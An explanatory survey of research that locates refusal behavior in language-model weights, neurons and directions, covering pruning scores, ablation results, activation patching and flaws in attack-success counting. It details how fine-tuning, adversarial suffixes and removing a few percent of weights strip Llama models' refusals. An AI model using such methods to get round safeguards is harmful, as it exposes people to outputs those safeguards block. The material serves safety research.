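# Locating safety behavior in the neurons and parameters of language models

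## Safety behavior and the parts of a language model

To locate safety behavior, researchers look for the parts of a language model that make it refuse harmful requests. A language model is a large neural network that continues text, and developers train chat versions such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse requests for help with things such as fraud and weapons. Researchers score each part of the network by how much it seems to matter to those refusals. They then remove or alter the highest-scoring parts and check whether the model still refuses.

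One reason researchers want to locate safety behavior is that safeguards are so easy to remove. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chat model from Meta, on a hundred harmful examples. After six training steps, the model answered 87.9 percent of harmful requests, up from 1.5 percent. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) proposed that so little training might undo refusal because refusal depends on a small fraction of the network.

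Knowing where safety behavior is located would also help developers protect it. They could freeze the relevant weights while a customer adapts the model to other work. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) calls this use a central motivation of the field. Auditors could monitor the same parts for signs of unsafe behavior. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) fed the activity of the neurons they had located into a simple classifier that predicts whether an answer will be harmful before the model writes it.

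### From a prompt to the next token

Today's chat models are mostly transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B. Researchers call this list the residual stream, because every layer of the network reads it and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the two additions that layer ℓ makes to the stream h as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

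h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

"Attn" stands for the layer's attention heads and "MLP" for its multi-layer perceptron, a block of neurons. Since the layers only add to the stream, its final value equals the token's starting numbers plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. Each part has its own term in this sum, so it makes sense to score parts individually. But the terms depend on one another, because a later layer's input includes what earlier layers added. Removing an early part therefore also changes what later parts contribute.

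Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a query, compares it with the keys of that token and every earlier one, and converts the matches into proportions that add up to one. It then mixes the tokens' values in those proportions and adds the result to the stream. In the phrase "A scared, winged creature", an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), heads can carry information from the earlier words into the stream of "creature", where the model predicts what comes next. The MLP then works on each token separately.

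An MLP neuron in a Llama-type model reads the stream through two rows of weights, a gate row and an up row, and writes to it through a third set of weights, its value vector. At each token, the neuron takes the dot product of the stream with each row, passes the gate row's result through an activation function, and multiplies that by the up row's result. The product is the neuron's activation for that token. The neuron then adds its value vector, multiplied by this activation, to the stream.

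For example, a stream might have only three numbers, (2, −1, 1), and a neuron might have gate row (1, 1, 0), up row (0.5, 0, 1) and value vector (0, 1, −1). The gate row gives 2 − 1 + 0 = 1, which is unchanged by an activation function that turns negative numbers into zero. The up row gives 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. The activation is therefore 1 × 2 = 2, and the neuron adds 2 × (0, 1, −1) = (0, 2, −2) to the stream, which becomes (2, 1, −1).

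Suppose this is the last layer and the model can choose between two next tokens, "Sorry" with output vector (0, 1, −1) and "Sure" with output vector (1, 0, 1). Multiplying the stream by each vector gives "Sorry" a score of 2 and "Sure" a score of 1, so "Sorry" has a 73 percent chance. Setting the neuron's activation to zero leaves the stream at (2, −1, 1), so the scores become −2 and 3 and the chance of "Sorry" falls below 1 percent. Researchers call this ablation, and some use an average value instead of zero. They can also ablate a single weight. Setting the last number of the up row to zero lowers the activation to 1, so the scores become 0 and 2 and "Sorry" has a 12 percent chance.

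Llama-2-7B has about seven billion weights, 350,000 MLP neurons and 1,024 attention heads, and a single neuron seldom determines the model's behavior alone. As Barez and colleagues explain, many neurons also respond strongly to several concepts that a person would consider unrelated. A neuron that makes "Sorry" more likely may therefore have a different function on other prompts.

Terminology varies between papers. A weight is one number in a matrix. A neuron is a unit with a row or column of weights and an activation for each token, but Wei and colleagues use "neuron" for a single weight. "Component" covers weights, neurons, heads and whole layers.

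### What safety training changes

A model fresh from pretraining on raw text has no particular habit of refusing. Developers add the habit afterwards, usually in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning they show the model requests together with good answers and adjust the weights so that those answers become more probable. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the loss, the quantity that training drives down, as a weighted mix:

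loss = α × (loss on refusing harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answering harmless ones)

The number α lies between 0 and 1. A larger α puts more weight on safety and may cost the model some usefulness.

The second stage trains the model on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chat model learns to produce answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of answers, such as a refusal that people preferred and a compliant answer they rejected. The stages can teach different things. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study on Hausa, supervised fine-tuning taught a model how to phrase a refusal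 fluently, and DPO taught it when to refuse. After DPO, the model still refused every harmful prompt and wrongly refused only 11 percent of harmless ones.

These objectives don't specify where in the network the change should go. Training adjusts whichever weights reduce the loss, so researchers have to find the location of refusal, if it has one, by experiment.

The evidence is better on where the change shows up in the output. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1 percent of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and that safety-trained and base models differ mostly in the probabilities of their first few tokens. The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful answers 68.6 percent of the time on its own, but 2.1 percent of the time when they made its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model could already continue a refusal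 once one had begun. A component might therefore matter a great deal to refusal even if it does little more than influence the choice of opening words.

### Refusal as a stand-in for safety

Refusal became the usual measure of safety partly because developers trained for it directly. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright. Refusals are also short, formulaic and easy to count. Most studies of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) define safety as refusing harmful prompts, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers increasingly question this definition.

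A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test that counts refusals, but it would be useless. Refusal can also depend on wording. Yuan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about pyrotechnics, and it answered the one that sounded like an engineering exercise but refused the one that sounded more suspicious. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training reward to an answer's helpfulness multiplied by its safety, so the model can earn a good reward by giving general information and leaving out the dangerous specifics. A test that counts refusals would wrongly score such an answer as a failure.

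Studies that locate safety behavior require access to a model's weights, so they mostly use open models such as Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen, many of which were released before that shift. Strictly speaking, these studies locate the parts of a model that matter for refusing.

Refusal can also be described without identifying particular components. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models and found in each a direction in the residual stream, a fixed pattern across all its numbers, that controlled refusal. Removing this direction stopped refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Many heads and neurons can write to the same direction at once, so finding it does not show which components produce it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues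 (2026) later found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, although pushing a model along any of them raised refusal rates in nearly the same way.

### The common procedure

Most of the studies use the same basic method, and the work of Wei and colleagues is a good example. They took 520 harmful instructions from the AdvBench collection and set aside 100 for testing. They paired the other 420 with Llama-2-7B-Chat's own refusals to form the identification dataset, the data on which a study computes its scores. They built a second dataset from ordinary instructions, filtering out anything related to safety.

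The researcher next gives each component an importance score, which estimates how much the component matters to the behavior in the dataset. Some scores come from pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting unneeded weights. Others compare activations before and after safety training. The researcher then ranks the components and takes those above a chosen cutoff as the safety region, so the region's size depends partly on that choice.

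The second dataset is needed because refusing also takes ordinary abilities. To refuse a request for five steps to commit fraud, a model has to parse the request, recognize fraud as illegal and compose a polite reply. Components that handle grammar will therefore score highly on refusals. Wei and colleagues score every weight on both datasets and exclude from the safety region any that rank highly on ordinary instructions.

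The researcher then ablates the region to test whether it is necessary, meaning that refusal fails without it. To test whether the region is sufficient, the researcher supplies it to a model that lacks the behavior. One way to do this is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with one recorded in another run or another model.

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from RealSafe-R1-7B, a safety-trained model, into the model it was made from. They tested the resulting hybrids on 30 AdvBench prompts that RealSafe-R1-7B refused and the original model answered. The hybrid with copied MLP weights refused 27 of these prompts, and the one with copied attention weights refused 10. MLP blocks hold most of the weights in such models, so the difference may be partly due to the number of weights copied. The MLP hybrid also refused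 11 of 30 harmless prompts, while none of the attention hybrids refused any.

That last count is one reason to measure more than refusal. The other standard measurement is utility, a model's performance on tasks unrelated to safety. Wei and colleagues report it as average accuracy on six public tests of reading, common sense and school science. Accuracy on such tests is weak evidence that a model can still write coherent paragraphs, and coherence also matters for the safety measurement.

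### Counting harmful answers

Studies usually report safety as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that count as answered. The term comes from jailbreak research, but researchers also use it when the only "attack" is an ablation.

Counting successful attacks by keyword takes the least computation. A program searches each response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. The alternative is to use a second language model as a judge, which classifies whether each response is harmful or answers the request. Wei and colleagues count by keyword, and Qi and colleagues use GPT-4 as a judge. Arditi and colleagues use both methods because keyword matching cannot detect whether a response is coherent or harmful.

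Keyword matching and judge models can disagree sharply about whether an attack succeeded. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and gave them to three open models. The attack succeeded 96.0 percent of the time when scored by keyword and 2.7 percent when scored by a judge model. The researchers read 50 of the responses from one model and found that 31 were translations of the request back into English. Judge models also make mistakes, and a disagreement alone does not show which score is wrong, but translating a request is clearly not answering it.

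For ablation studies this is a serious problem, because an ablation can damage the very thing that keyword counting takes for granted. Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic. If a is the true share of harmful answers, t the share of those that the judge catches and f the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags, then the expected result is

ASR = t × a + f × (1 − a)

Suppose a model never answers harmful requests, but a keyword count wrongly flags 5 percent of its responses as answers. Its ASR is then 5 percent. After an ablation, the model answers 10 percent of the requests and produces gibberish for most of the rest. If the count flags all the real answers and 80 percent of the other responses, the ASR rises to 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.90 = 82 percent. A reader would conclude that the ablation had removed the safeguard, when the model had mostly lost the ability to write.

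Comparing two rates also requires that the models had the same number of tries. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a request with a 1 percent chance of success on each independent try succeeds at least once in 90 tries about 60 percent of the time.

### Three separate questions

Li and colleagues set out what a safety region would have to satisfy to deserve the name, and their criteria amount to three questions.

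Reliability here means that changing the region changes safety behavior. Ablating the region should make the model answer more harmful requests, and strengthening or protecting it should have some effect in the other direction.

A change has locality if it leaves the model's other abilities intact. The first test isn't enough without this one, because severely damaging a model can also stop it from refusing. Deleting an entire layer, for example, might pass the first test and fail this one.

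Li and colleagues use the term convergent identifiability for the criterion that different datasets should lead to the same region. If the region is a property of the model, a second set of harmful prompts should pick out nearly the same components as the first, and the overlap between the two sets of components can be measured. They write that earlier studies had mostly tested the first two criteria to some extent but had not checked this one. A region can meet the first two criteria and still fail this one. Two datasets could pick out largely different sets of weights, and removing either set could stop the refusals without affecting anything else. Each result would then identify a place where refusal can be disrupted, without establishing that refusal is located there.

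## Scoring the weights of Llama 2 for removal

Wei and colleagues tested reliability and locality on two open chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat. They chose these models because Meta had published their weights and trained them extensively for safety. Removing the smaller model's weights one at a time would take about seven billion runs through the data, so they needed a quick estimate of how much each weight matters. They borrowed two scores, SNIP and Wanda, from research on pruning. They also devised ActSVD, a method for finding important directions in a layer's output instead of important weights.

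All of these methods work from examples. For the safety scores, Wei and colleagues sampled 128 request-refusal pairs from a pool of 420 harmful requests with about 17 refusals each. For the utility scores, they sampled 128 ordinary instructions and their answers from a cleaned version of Alpaca, a public collection of training examples.

### SNIP: the estimated change in loss

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, proposed their score as a way to delete connections from a network before training it. The score estimates how much the loss would change if a weight were zero. In the work of Wei and colleagues, the loss for one example is

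L = −log p(response | prompt)

When the response is a refusal, a low loss means the model is likely to produce it. If zeroing a weight raises the loss, the refusal becomes less likely.

To get the estimate, Lee and colleagues attach a multiplier c to each weight w, so that the network uses c × w. The weight is present when c is 1 and absent when c is 0. They then ask how fast the loss changes as c starts to move away from 1. By the chain rule, that rate is

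∂L/∂c = w × ∂L/∂w

If the loss kept changing at this rate until c reached 0, removing the weight would change the loss by

L(without w) − L(with w) ≈ −w × ∂L/∂w

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the loss as a straight line between the weight's present value and zero. A single forward and backward pass through the network gives ∂L/∂w for every weight at once, which is why the method is fast. The score is the size of the estimate, without its sign:

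SNIP score = |w × ∂L/∂w|

Wei and colleagues compute the score on each example and then average over examples. They take the absolute value before averaging so that opposite effects don't cancel out. A weight that raises the probability of some refusals and lowers that of others therefore still gets a high score.

Ignoring the sign made sense for Lee and colleagues, who wanted to keep every connection that strongly influenced the loss in either direction, because training would adjust it later. In a finished model the sign matters, because a weight whose removal would make refusals more likely can score as highly for "safety" as one whose removal would make them less likely.

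The following row of four weights shows how this works, with a single refusal and a single ordinary answer as the data.

| Weight | Safety gradient | Safety score | Utility gradient | Utility score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The weight −0.5 has the highest safety score, although it is a quarter the size of the largest weight. Zeroing it would raise the loss on the refusal by about 0.4, which would multiply the refusal's probability by about 0.67. The weight 2.0 has the next highest score, but zeroing it would lower the loss by about 0.2 and make the refusal more likely.

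The straight-line assumption can also fail. If the loss is at a minimum with respect to a weight, the weight's gradient and score are both zero, even if removing it would raise the loss sharply. The score also estimates the effect of removing one weight alone, while ablating 3 percent of Llama-2-7B removes about 200 million weights together. A high score is therefore a reason to test a weight, but it doesn't prove that the weight matters.

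### Wanda: the change in a layer's output

Wanda scores weights without using the loss. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a way to shrink trained language models without retraining them. The paper points out that the older practice of deleting the smallest weights goes wrong when the inputs differ greatly in scale. A row with two weights computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so a small w₁ can contribute more than a large w₂ if x₁ is much larger than x₂. Inputs do differ this much in large language models, where a few features have values about 100 times the typical size.

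The Wanda score multiplies the size of a weight by the size of its input:

Wanda score = |w| × ‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ is the norm of the input, the square root of the sum of its squared values over all tokens in the dataset. The product is exactly how much the row's output would change, measured by the same norm, if that weight were set to zero. Wei and colleagues count only the response tokens, not the prompt tokens, because they want to know what matters for producing the refusal.

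Suppose the inputs to the four weights above have norms of 1, 3, 1 and 1 on the refusal. The Wanda scores are then 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.1, so Wanda ranks the weight 2.0 highest, while SNIP ranks the weight −0.5 highest. The rankings can differ because a weight can change a layer's output a great deal without affecting whether the model refuses, and only SNIP measures the effect on the words of the refusal. Wei and colleagues found in early experiments that SNIP worked slightly better, and used it alone for their main results on weights.

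With both scores, they ranked each weight against the others in its row rather than against the whole model, because Sun and colleagues had found that pruned language models performed better when weights were compared within rows. But this method makes every row contribute the same share of top-scoring weights, whatever the model has learned. The even spread of those weights through the network is therefore not evidence about where refusal is located.

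### Why the top safety weights are not enough

Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Whichever of the two scores they used, the model stopped refusing, but its mean accuracy on six tests of general ability fell from 0.58 to about 0.35.

That is no better than guessing. BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), WinoGrande (filling a blank in a sentence) and RTE (judging whether one sentence follows from another) offer two choices. HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible ending), ARC-Challenge (school science) and OpenBookQA (science questions that also need common knowledge) offer four, according to the survey of such tests in *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), though a few ARC questions have three or five. Random guessing would therefore average about (3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.25) / 6 = 0.375.

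A model in this condition probably can't write a refusal or much other text. Wei and colleagues likewise suggest that it may no longer be able to write grammatically.

Apple's *The Super Weight* describes a handful of weights that can cause such a collapse if altered, destroying a model's ability to write coherent text. Some of the top-scoring weights in Llama 2 may be of this kind, though the effect varies between models. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) reproduced the collapse in five models by removing weights that earlier work had identified, but found no measurable effect when they removed the largest weights in five other models.

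### Set difference

To exclude weights that the model needs for everything, Wei and colleagues take the top q percent of each row by safety score and subtract any weight that is also in the top p percent by utility score:

safety region = (top q percent for safety) − (top p percent for utility)

In the example row, the top two weights for safety are −0.5 and 2.0, and the top two for utility are 2.0 and 1.0. The weight 2.0 is on both lists, so the set difference excludes it and leaves only −0.5. That weight has a safety score of 0.4 and a utility score of 0.01, so zeroing it should make the refusal less likely and barely affect the ordinary answer.

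The result depends on the cutoffs. If the researcher took the top three weights for safety and only the top one for utility, the region would also include the weight 1.0, although its utility score is eight times its safety score. Set difference uses only the weights' ranks, not how far apart their scores are. The utility scores also don't measure abilities that the utility dataset doesn't exercise, so a weight that matters only for an ability such as translation could end up in the safety region.

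### ActSVD and orthogonal projection

A layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and produces a list of output numbers. The behavior of interest may depend on a combination of these numbers, which no single weight controls. ActSVD therefore collects the layer's outputs over all the response tokens and applies singular value decomposition, a standard technique from linear algebra. This finds the direction in which the outputs are largest overall, then the largest direction at right angles to it, and so on. If the columns of U are the top r directions, then

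Ŵ = U Uᵀ W

is a matrix that keeps the part of the output lying in those directions and discards the rest. Wei and colleagues prove that no other matrix limited to r directions reproduces the layer's original outputs more closely, in total squared error. They call the part of W that belongs to a single direction a "rank".

Suppose a layer has two output numbers, and its outputs on refusals are largest along the diagonal (1, 1). If the layer outputs (3, 1) for a token, the part along the diagonal is (2, 2). Removing the top safety rank would subtract that part and leave (1, −1).

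Removing top safety ranks does the same damage as removing top safety weights. When Wei and colleagues removed only the top rank of 4,096, mean accuracy fell to 0.38, again the level of guessing. The largest direction in a model's refusals is probably one the model uses for most text.

Orthogonal projection deals with this in the way that set difference does for weights. Write Πˢ for the projection onto the important safety directions and Πᵘ for the projection onto the important utility directions. Wei and colleagues subtract from W the matrix

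ΔW = (I − Πᵘ) Πˢ W

where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing. Reading from the right, Πˢ W picks out the part of the output in the safety directions, and (I − Πᵘ) strips from it anything in the utility directions. If the utility direction in the example is (1, 0), the safety part (2, 2) becomes (0, 2). Subtracting that from the output leaves (3, 1) − (0, 2) = (3, −1). The first number is still 3.

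In general, the layer's output in the utility directions stays exactly the same for a given input, because Πᵘ(I − Πᵘ) is zero. This guarantee covers only one layer at a time. Every later layer receives changed inputs, so utility still has to be measured on the whole model.

### What removal did to refusals

Wei and colleagues gave the altered models the 100 AdvBench requests that they had set aside, and measured ASR under three conditions. For the plain ASR, which reflects normal use, they drew one response per request and kept the model's system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message). They left out the system prompt in the other two conditions, which are attacks. For the suffix ASR, they added to each request a string of characters that had been optimized in an earlier attack to prevent refusals. For the sampling ASR, they left out the usual chat formatting, drew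 five random responses to each request and counted a success if any of the five was not a refusal.

The table gives some of the best results from the many cutoffs tried for both methods. Before any removal, the plain ASR of the 7B model was zero.

| Model | Removed | Plain ASR | Suffix ASR | Sampling ASR | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | under 1% of weights | 6% | 97% | 89% | 0.58 |
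| 7B | under 3% of weights | 92% | 97% | 95% | 0.51 |
| 7B | under 2.5% of ranks | 71% | 97% | 92% | 0.58 |
| 13B | under 1% of weights | 30% | 82% | 83% | 0.60 |
| 13B | under 3% of weights | 96% | 98% | 92% | 0.54 |
| 13B | under 2.5% of ranks | 41% | 97% | 91% | 0.61 |
| 13B | under 2.5% of ranks | 91% | 100% | 95% | 0.52 |

These figures are the basis for the paper's best-known claim, that the regions critical for safety make up about 3 percent of the weights or 2.5 percent of the ranks. The two percentages aren't comparable, because removing even one rank usually changes nearly every weight in the matrix.

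The evidence for reliability is strong by the study's own measure. Removing a small part of either model made it stop refusing. Removing much less was enough when adversarial suffixes were also used, although these already worked to some extent on the unaltered 7B model. On the 13B model, they never worked before the removal.

The evidence for locality is more uneven. On the 7B model, ablating weights raised plain ASR to 92 percent but lowered accuracy to 0.51. Removing ranks did better, raising plain ASR to 71 percent with no loss of accuracy. On the 13B model, none of the best settings that Wei and colleagues list combined high plain ASR with preserved accuracy. Wherever accuracy stayed at 0.60 or above, plain ASR was 41 percent or less. They chose these settings from a large search, so the figures probably also make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

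Wei and colleagues also made a second safety dataset that kept the opening judgment of each refusal, such as "I am sorry", and dropped the explanation. Set difference worked about equally well with either dataset. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. The located weights may have more to do with starting a refusal than with judging whether a request is harmful.

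### How much ability survived

Wei and colleagues wrote in an early workshop abstract that removing the regions compromised safety "without significantly impacting utility". They changed this to "only mildly impacting utility" in a later version of the paper, but even that understates how much removing the weights reduced utility.

In part of the study, Wei and colleagues treat a mean accuracy above 0.5 as reasonable utility. The original model scored 0.58 and guessing would score 0.375, so a model at 0.5 has lost about 40 percent of its above-chance accuracy, compared with 14 percent of its total accuracy. Wei and colleagues do not make this above-chance calculation. By the same measure, the 7B model with a plain ASR of 92 percent has lost about a third. The ablation of ranks at 0.58 has lost almost nothing, so it is better evidence that refusal can fail while other abilities remain.

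Multiple-choice accuracy can also stay fairly high in a model that no longer writes properly. Subramanian and colleagues removed the super weights from OLMo-7B, an open model, and its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose 4,400-fold. Its accuracy on an easy science test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. To answer such a question, the model just has to give the right answer a higher probability than three fixed alternatives, which it can do even when its own sentences would be gibberish.

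Wei and colleagues measured utility only by multiple-choice tests, so their results leave this possibility open. A similar experiment by Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, comes closer to settling it. They used the same two-dataset design and six tests, but scored whole neurons and channels by how much their activations vary, and also measured perplexity. From Llama-2-7B-Chat they removed the 1.3 percent of units that scored high for safety relative to utility. Without a system prompt, ASR rose from 18 to 84 percent. Mean accuracy fell from 58.3 to 56.9 percent and perplexity rose only from 6.5 to 6.8, so the model could evidently still write. With a system prompt, ASR rose much less, from 3 to 19 percent.

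Li and Kim also removed other groups of units for comparison. Removing 14.8 percent of the model, chosen for low scores on both datasets, left ASR without a system prompt almost unchanged at 19 percent. Removing 13.3 percent, chosen for utility scores that were high relative to their safety scores, raised perplexity to 180 and lowered accuracy to 42.7 percent. ASR also rose to 48 percent, although Li and Kim had picked these units for having little to do with safety. General damage can therefore account for part of a rise in ASR, but removing the far smaller group of safety units raised ASR more.

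Wei and colleagues have no such comparison for their main result. They removed random weights only in a separate experiment on low-scoring weights, where removing 10 percent at random pushed accuracy below 0.5 and noticeably weakened refusals. They do not report the effect of removing a random 3 percent.

Their way of counting successes makes this gap more serious. All three versions of ASR rely on keyword matching, so incoherent text counts as a success. The sampling ASR is especially prone to this error because one odd response in five is enough for a request to count as a success. The error can be large even for an unaltered model. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 AdvBench requests to the original Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 times each, without rewording them. Every request succeeded by keyword matching, but only half did according to a judge model, and some responses were incoherent or unrelated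 to the request. For the altered Llama 2 models, the share of supposed successes that contained harmful content is unknown.

### Attention heads and MLP layers

Wei and colleagues compared set difference with probing, a common way to find out what information a component carries. They ran 420 harmful and 420 harmless instructions through the model and recorded the output of every attention head. For each head, they trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds of instruction apart. In the 7B model, the classifiers for about half of the 1,024 heads were more than 95 percent accurate on instructions held back from training, and the least accurate classifier reached 78 percent.

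They then removed the heads with the best classifiers, varying the number from 10 to 300. At any level of utility, this raised ASR less than set difference did, in both models. A head can carry information about harm without the model using that head to refuse. When nearly every head carries this information, a high probing score doesn't distinguish one head from another.

The comparison doesn't cleanly test probing against SNIP. Removing one head from the 7B model deletes about two million weights at once, including many needed for ordinary tasks, while set difference can pick individual weights. Probing might do better if applied to smaller parts, and Wei and colleagues suggest trying it on MLP layers.

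The Jaccard index measures the overlap between each matrix's top safety weights and its top utility weights. It is the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on at least one. In the example row above, the lists are {−0.5, 2.0} and {2.0, 1.0}, which share one weight out of three, so the index is 1/3. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the index was lower in MLP layers than in attention layers. The leading safety and utility directions from ActSVD also overlapped less in the MLP layers.

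So it should be easier to remove safety from MLP layers without harming utility. This doesn't show that MLP layers contribute more to refusal, since two lists can be very different even in a layer that has little influence on either behavior. Zong and colleagues provide more direct evidence that they do. In their experiment, copying MLP weights transferred more refusals than copying attention weights, though it involved another model and unequal numbers of weights.

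### Removing the least relevant weights

If high-scoring weights support refusal, some low-scoring ones may hinder it. Wei and colleagues tested this by removing increasing amounts of the weights with the lowest safety scores. In the 7B model, accuracy stayed above 0.5 well past the point where random removal made it collapse, and plain ASR stayed near zero with up to 55 percent of the weights removed. The model also became slightly more resistant to repeated sampling. Removing the least important ranks had a similar effect.

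Wei and colleagues conclude that the weights least important for safety may undermine it, and that their scores are therefore valid. The model's stability supports the scores, because it shows that they can identify weights that refusals don't need. The improvement is harder to interpret, because a SNIP score near zero predicts that removing the weight will leave refusals about as likely as before, not more likely. One possible explanation is that removing half of a model's weights makes its random responses less varied, so that five samples offer fewer chances of a failure to refuse.

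The gain was also inconsistent. Removing the lowest-scoring weights made the 13B model slightly more resistant with SNIP scores but less resistant with Wanda scores. When Li and Kim removed their low-scoring units, ASR barely changed in Llama 2 and fell from 29 to 24 percent in Llama-3-8B-Instruct without a system prompt.

### Beyond Llama 2

Both models in the study belong to one family, and Wei and colleagues note that models with other training data and methods might behave differently. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) later applied SNIP and Wanda to models that process both images and text, to find which of the weights deleted by compression matter for safety. Li and colleagues recomputed both scores with other identification datasets. The scores have been harder to put to practical use than first seemed likely, because freezing the high-scoring weights gave little protection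 against later fine-tuning in Wei and colleagues' tests.

The ablation result itself also holds in at least one newer Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When Li and Kim removed 1.4 percent of its units, ASR rose from 2 to 80 percent with a system prompt and from 29 to 93 percent without one. Mean accuracy fell from 61.2 to 57.6 percent, and perplexity rose from 7.7 to 9.1.

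## Comparing neurons before and after safety training

Wei and colleagues removed weights from a finished chat model. Chen and colleagues instead tried to restore safety. They compared a model before and after a round of safety training and ranked its neurons by how much their activations had changed. They then copied the top neurons' activations from the later version into the earlier one to see whether its answers became safer.

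### Training that only rescales neurons

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. They then applied DPO to each model, using pairs of answers from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset. In that part, people try to draw harmful responses out of a model. The study compared each fine-tuned model before and after DPO. The models were already somewhat safe before DPO because ShareGPT contains some safe responses.

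Comparing a neuron's activation in two models makes sense only if the neuron does the same thing in both. Ordinary fine-tuning can change the rows a neuron uses to read the stream and the value vector it adds to the stream, so the same activation could have different effects in the two models. To avoid this, the researchers trained with (IA)³, a method that leaves the original weights alone and learns a multiplier for each neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 and the value vector (0, 1, −1), so that it adds (0, 2, −2) to the stream. A multiplier of 1.5 raises the activation to 3, and the neuron adds (0, 3, −3). Training with (IA)³ can therefore change how strongly a neuron writes to the stream, but not which pattern it writes. In Llama-2-7B, this means learning about 350,000 multipliers, which is 0.005 percent of the number of parameters that full fine-tuning would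 adjust.

### Ranking neurons by how much they changed

Chen and colleagues had the fine-tuned model answer 200 prompts from HH-RLHF. They ran both models on these prompts and answers, and recorded each neuron's activation at every position where the model predicts a token of the answer. They call this generation-time activation contrasting. Both models have to read the same text, since otherwise a neuron's activation might differ only because the words did. The neuron's change score is the root mean square of the differences:

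change score = √[ (1/N) × Σ (activation before − activation after)² ]

The sum runs over all N answer tokens in the dataset, about 40,000 in this study. With an answer of only three tokens, three neurons might score as follows.

| Neuron | Activations before DPO | Activations after DPO | Change score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.24 |
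| C | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 0 |

Neuron A's activation changes by 0.1, −0.1 and 0.5. The squares are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.25, their average is 0.09, and the square root of that is 0.3. Neuron B has the same average activation before and after, but its score is above zero because squaring keeps its rise and fall from canceling out. Neuron C is the most active of the three but scores zero because DPO didn't change its activation.

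DPO can change a neuron's activation either by changing the neuron's own multiplier or by changing earlier neurons, which alters the stream that this neuron reads. The score doesn't distinguish between the two, so a high-scoring neuron may only be reacting to changes elsewhere. The score also leaves out the size of the value vector, which determines how much a change in activation affects the stream.

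Few neurons changed much, with only 876 in Llama-2-7B scoring above 0.1. The highest-scoring neurons in Llama and Mistral were mostly in later layers, while Gemma's were mainly in the first and last layers. Chen and colleagues also checked which tokens the top neurons' value vectors make more likely, and found food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing related to safety. These neurons therefore don't contribute to safe answers simply by promoting words like "sorry" or "illegal".

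### Copying activations one token at a time

Researchers usually apply activation patching to tasks with a short, fixed answer. For example, they might copy some activations into a model reading "The capital of France is" and measure how much more likely "Paris" becomes. Safety has no such target token, because a model can decline a request in many ways and an answer that begins harmlessly can become harmful later. Chen and colleagues therefore needed to patch the model while it wrote a whole answer.

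Dynamic activation patching makes a new recording of the DPO model's activations for every token. Reusing a single recording wouldn't work, because the patched model may write something that the DPO model did not, and the recorded activations would then belong to a different text.

1. The DPO model reads the request, and the researcher records the activations of the selected neurons.
2. The fine-tuned model reads the same request with the recorded activations in place of its own. All its other neurons work as usual.
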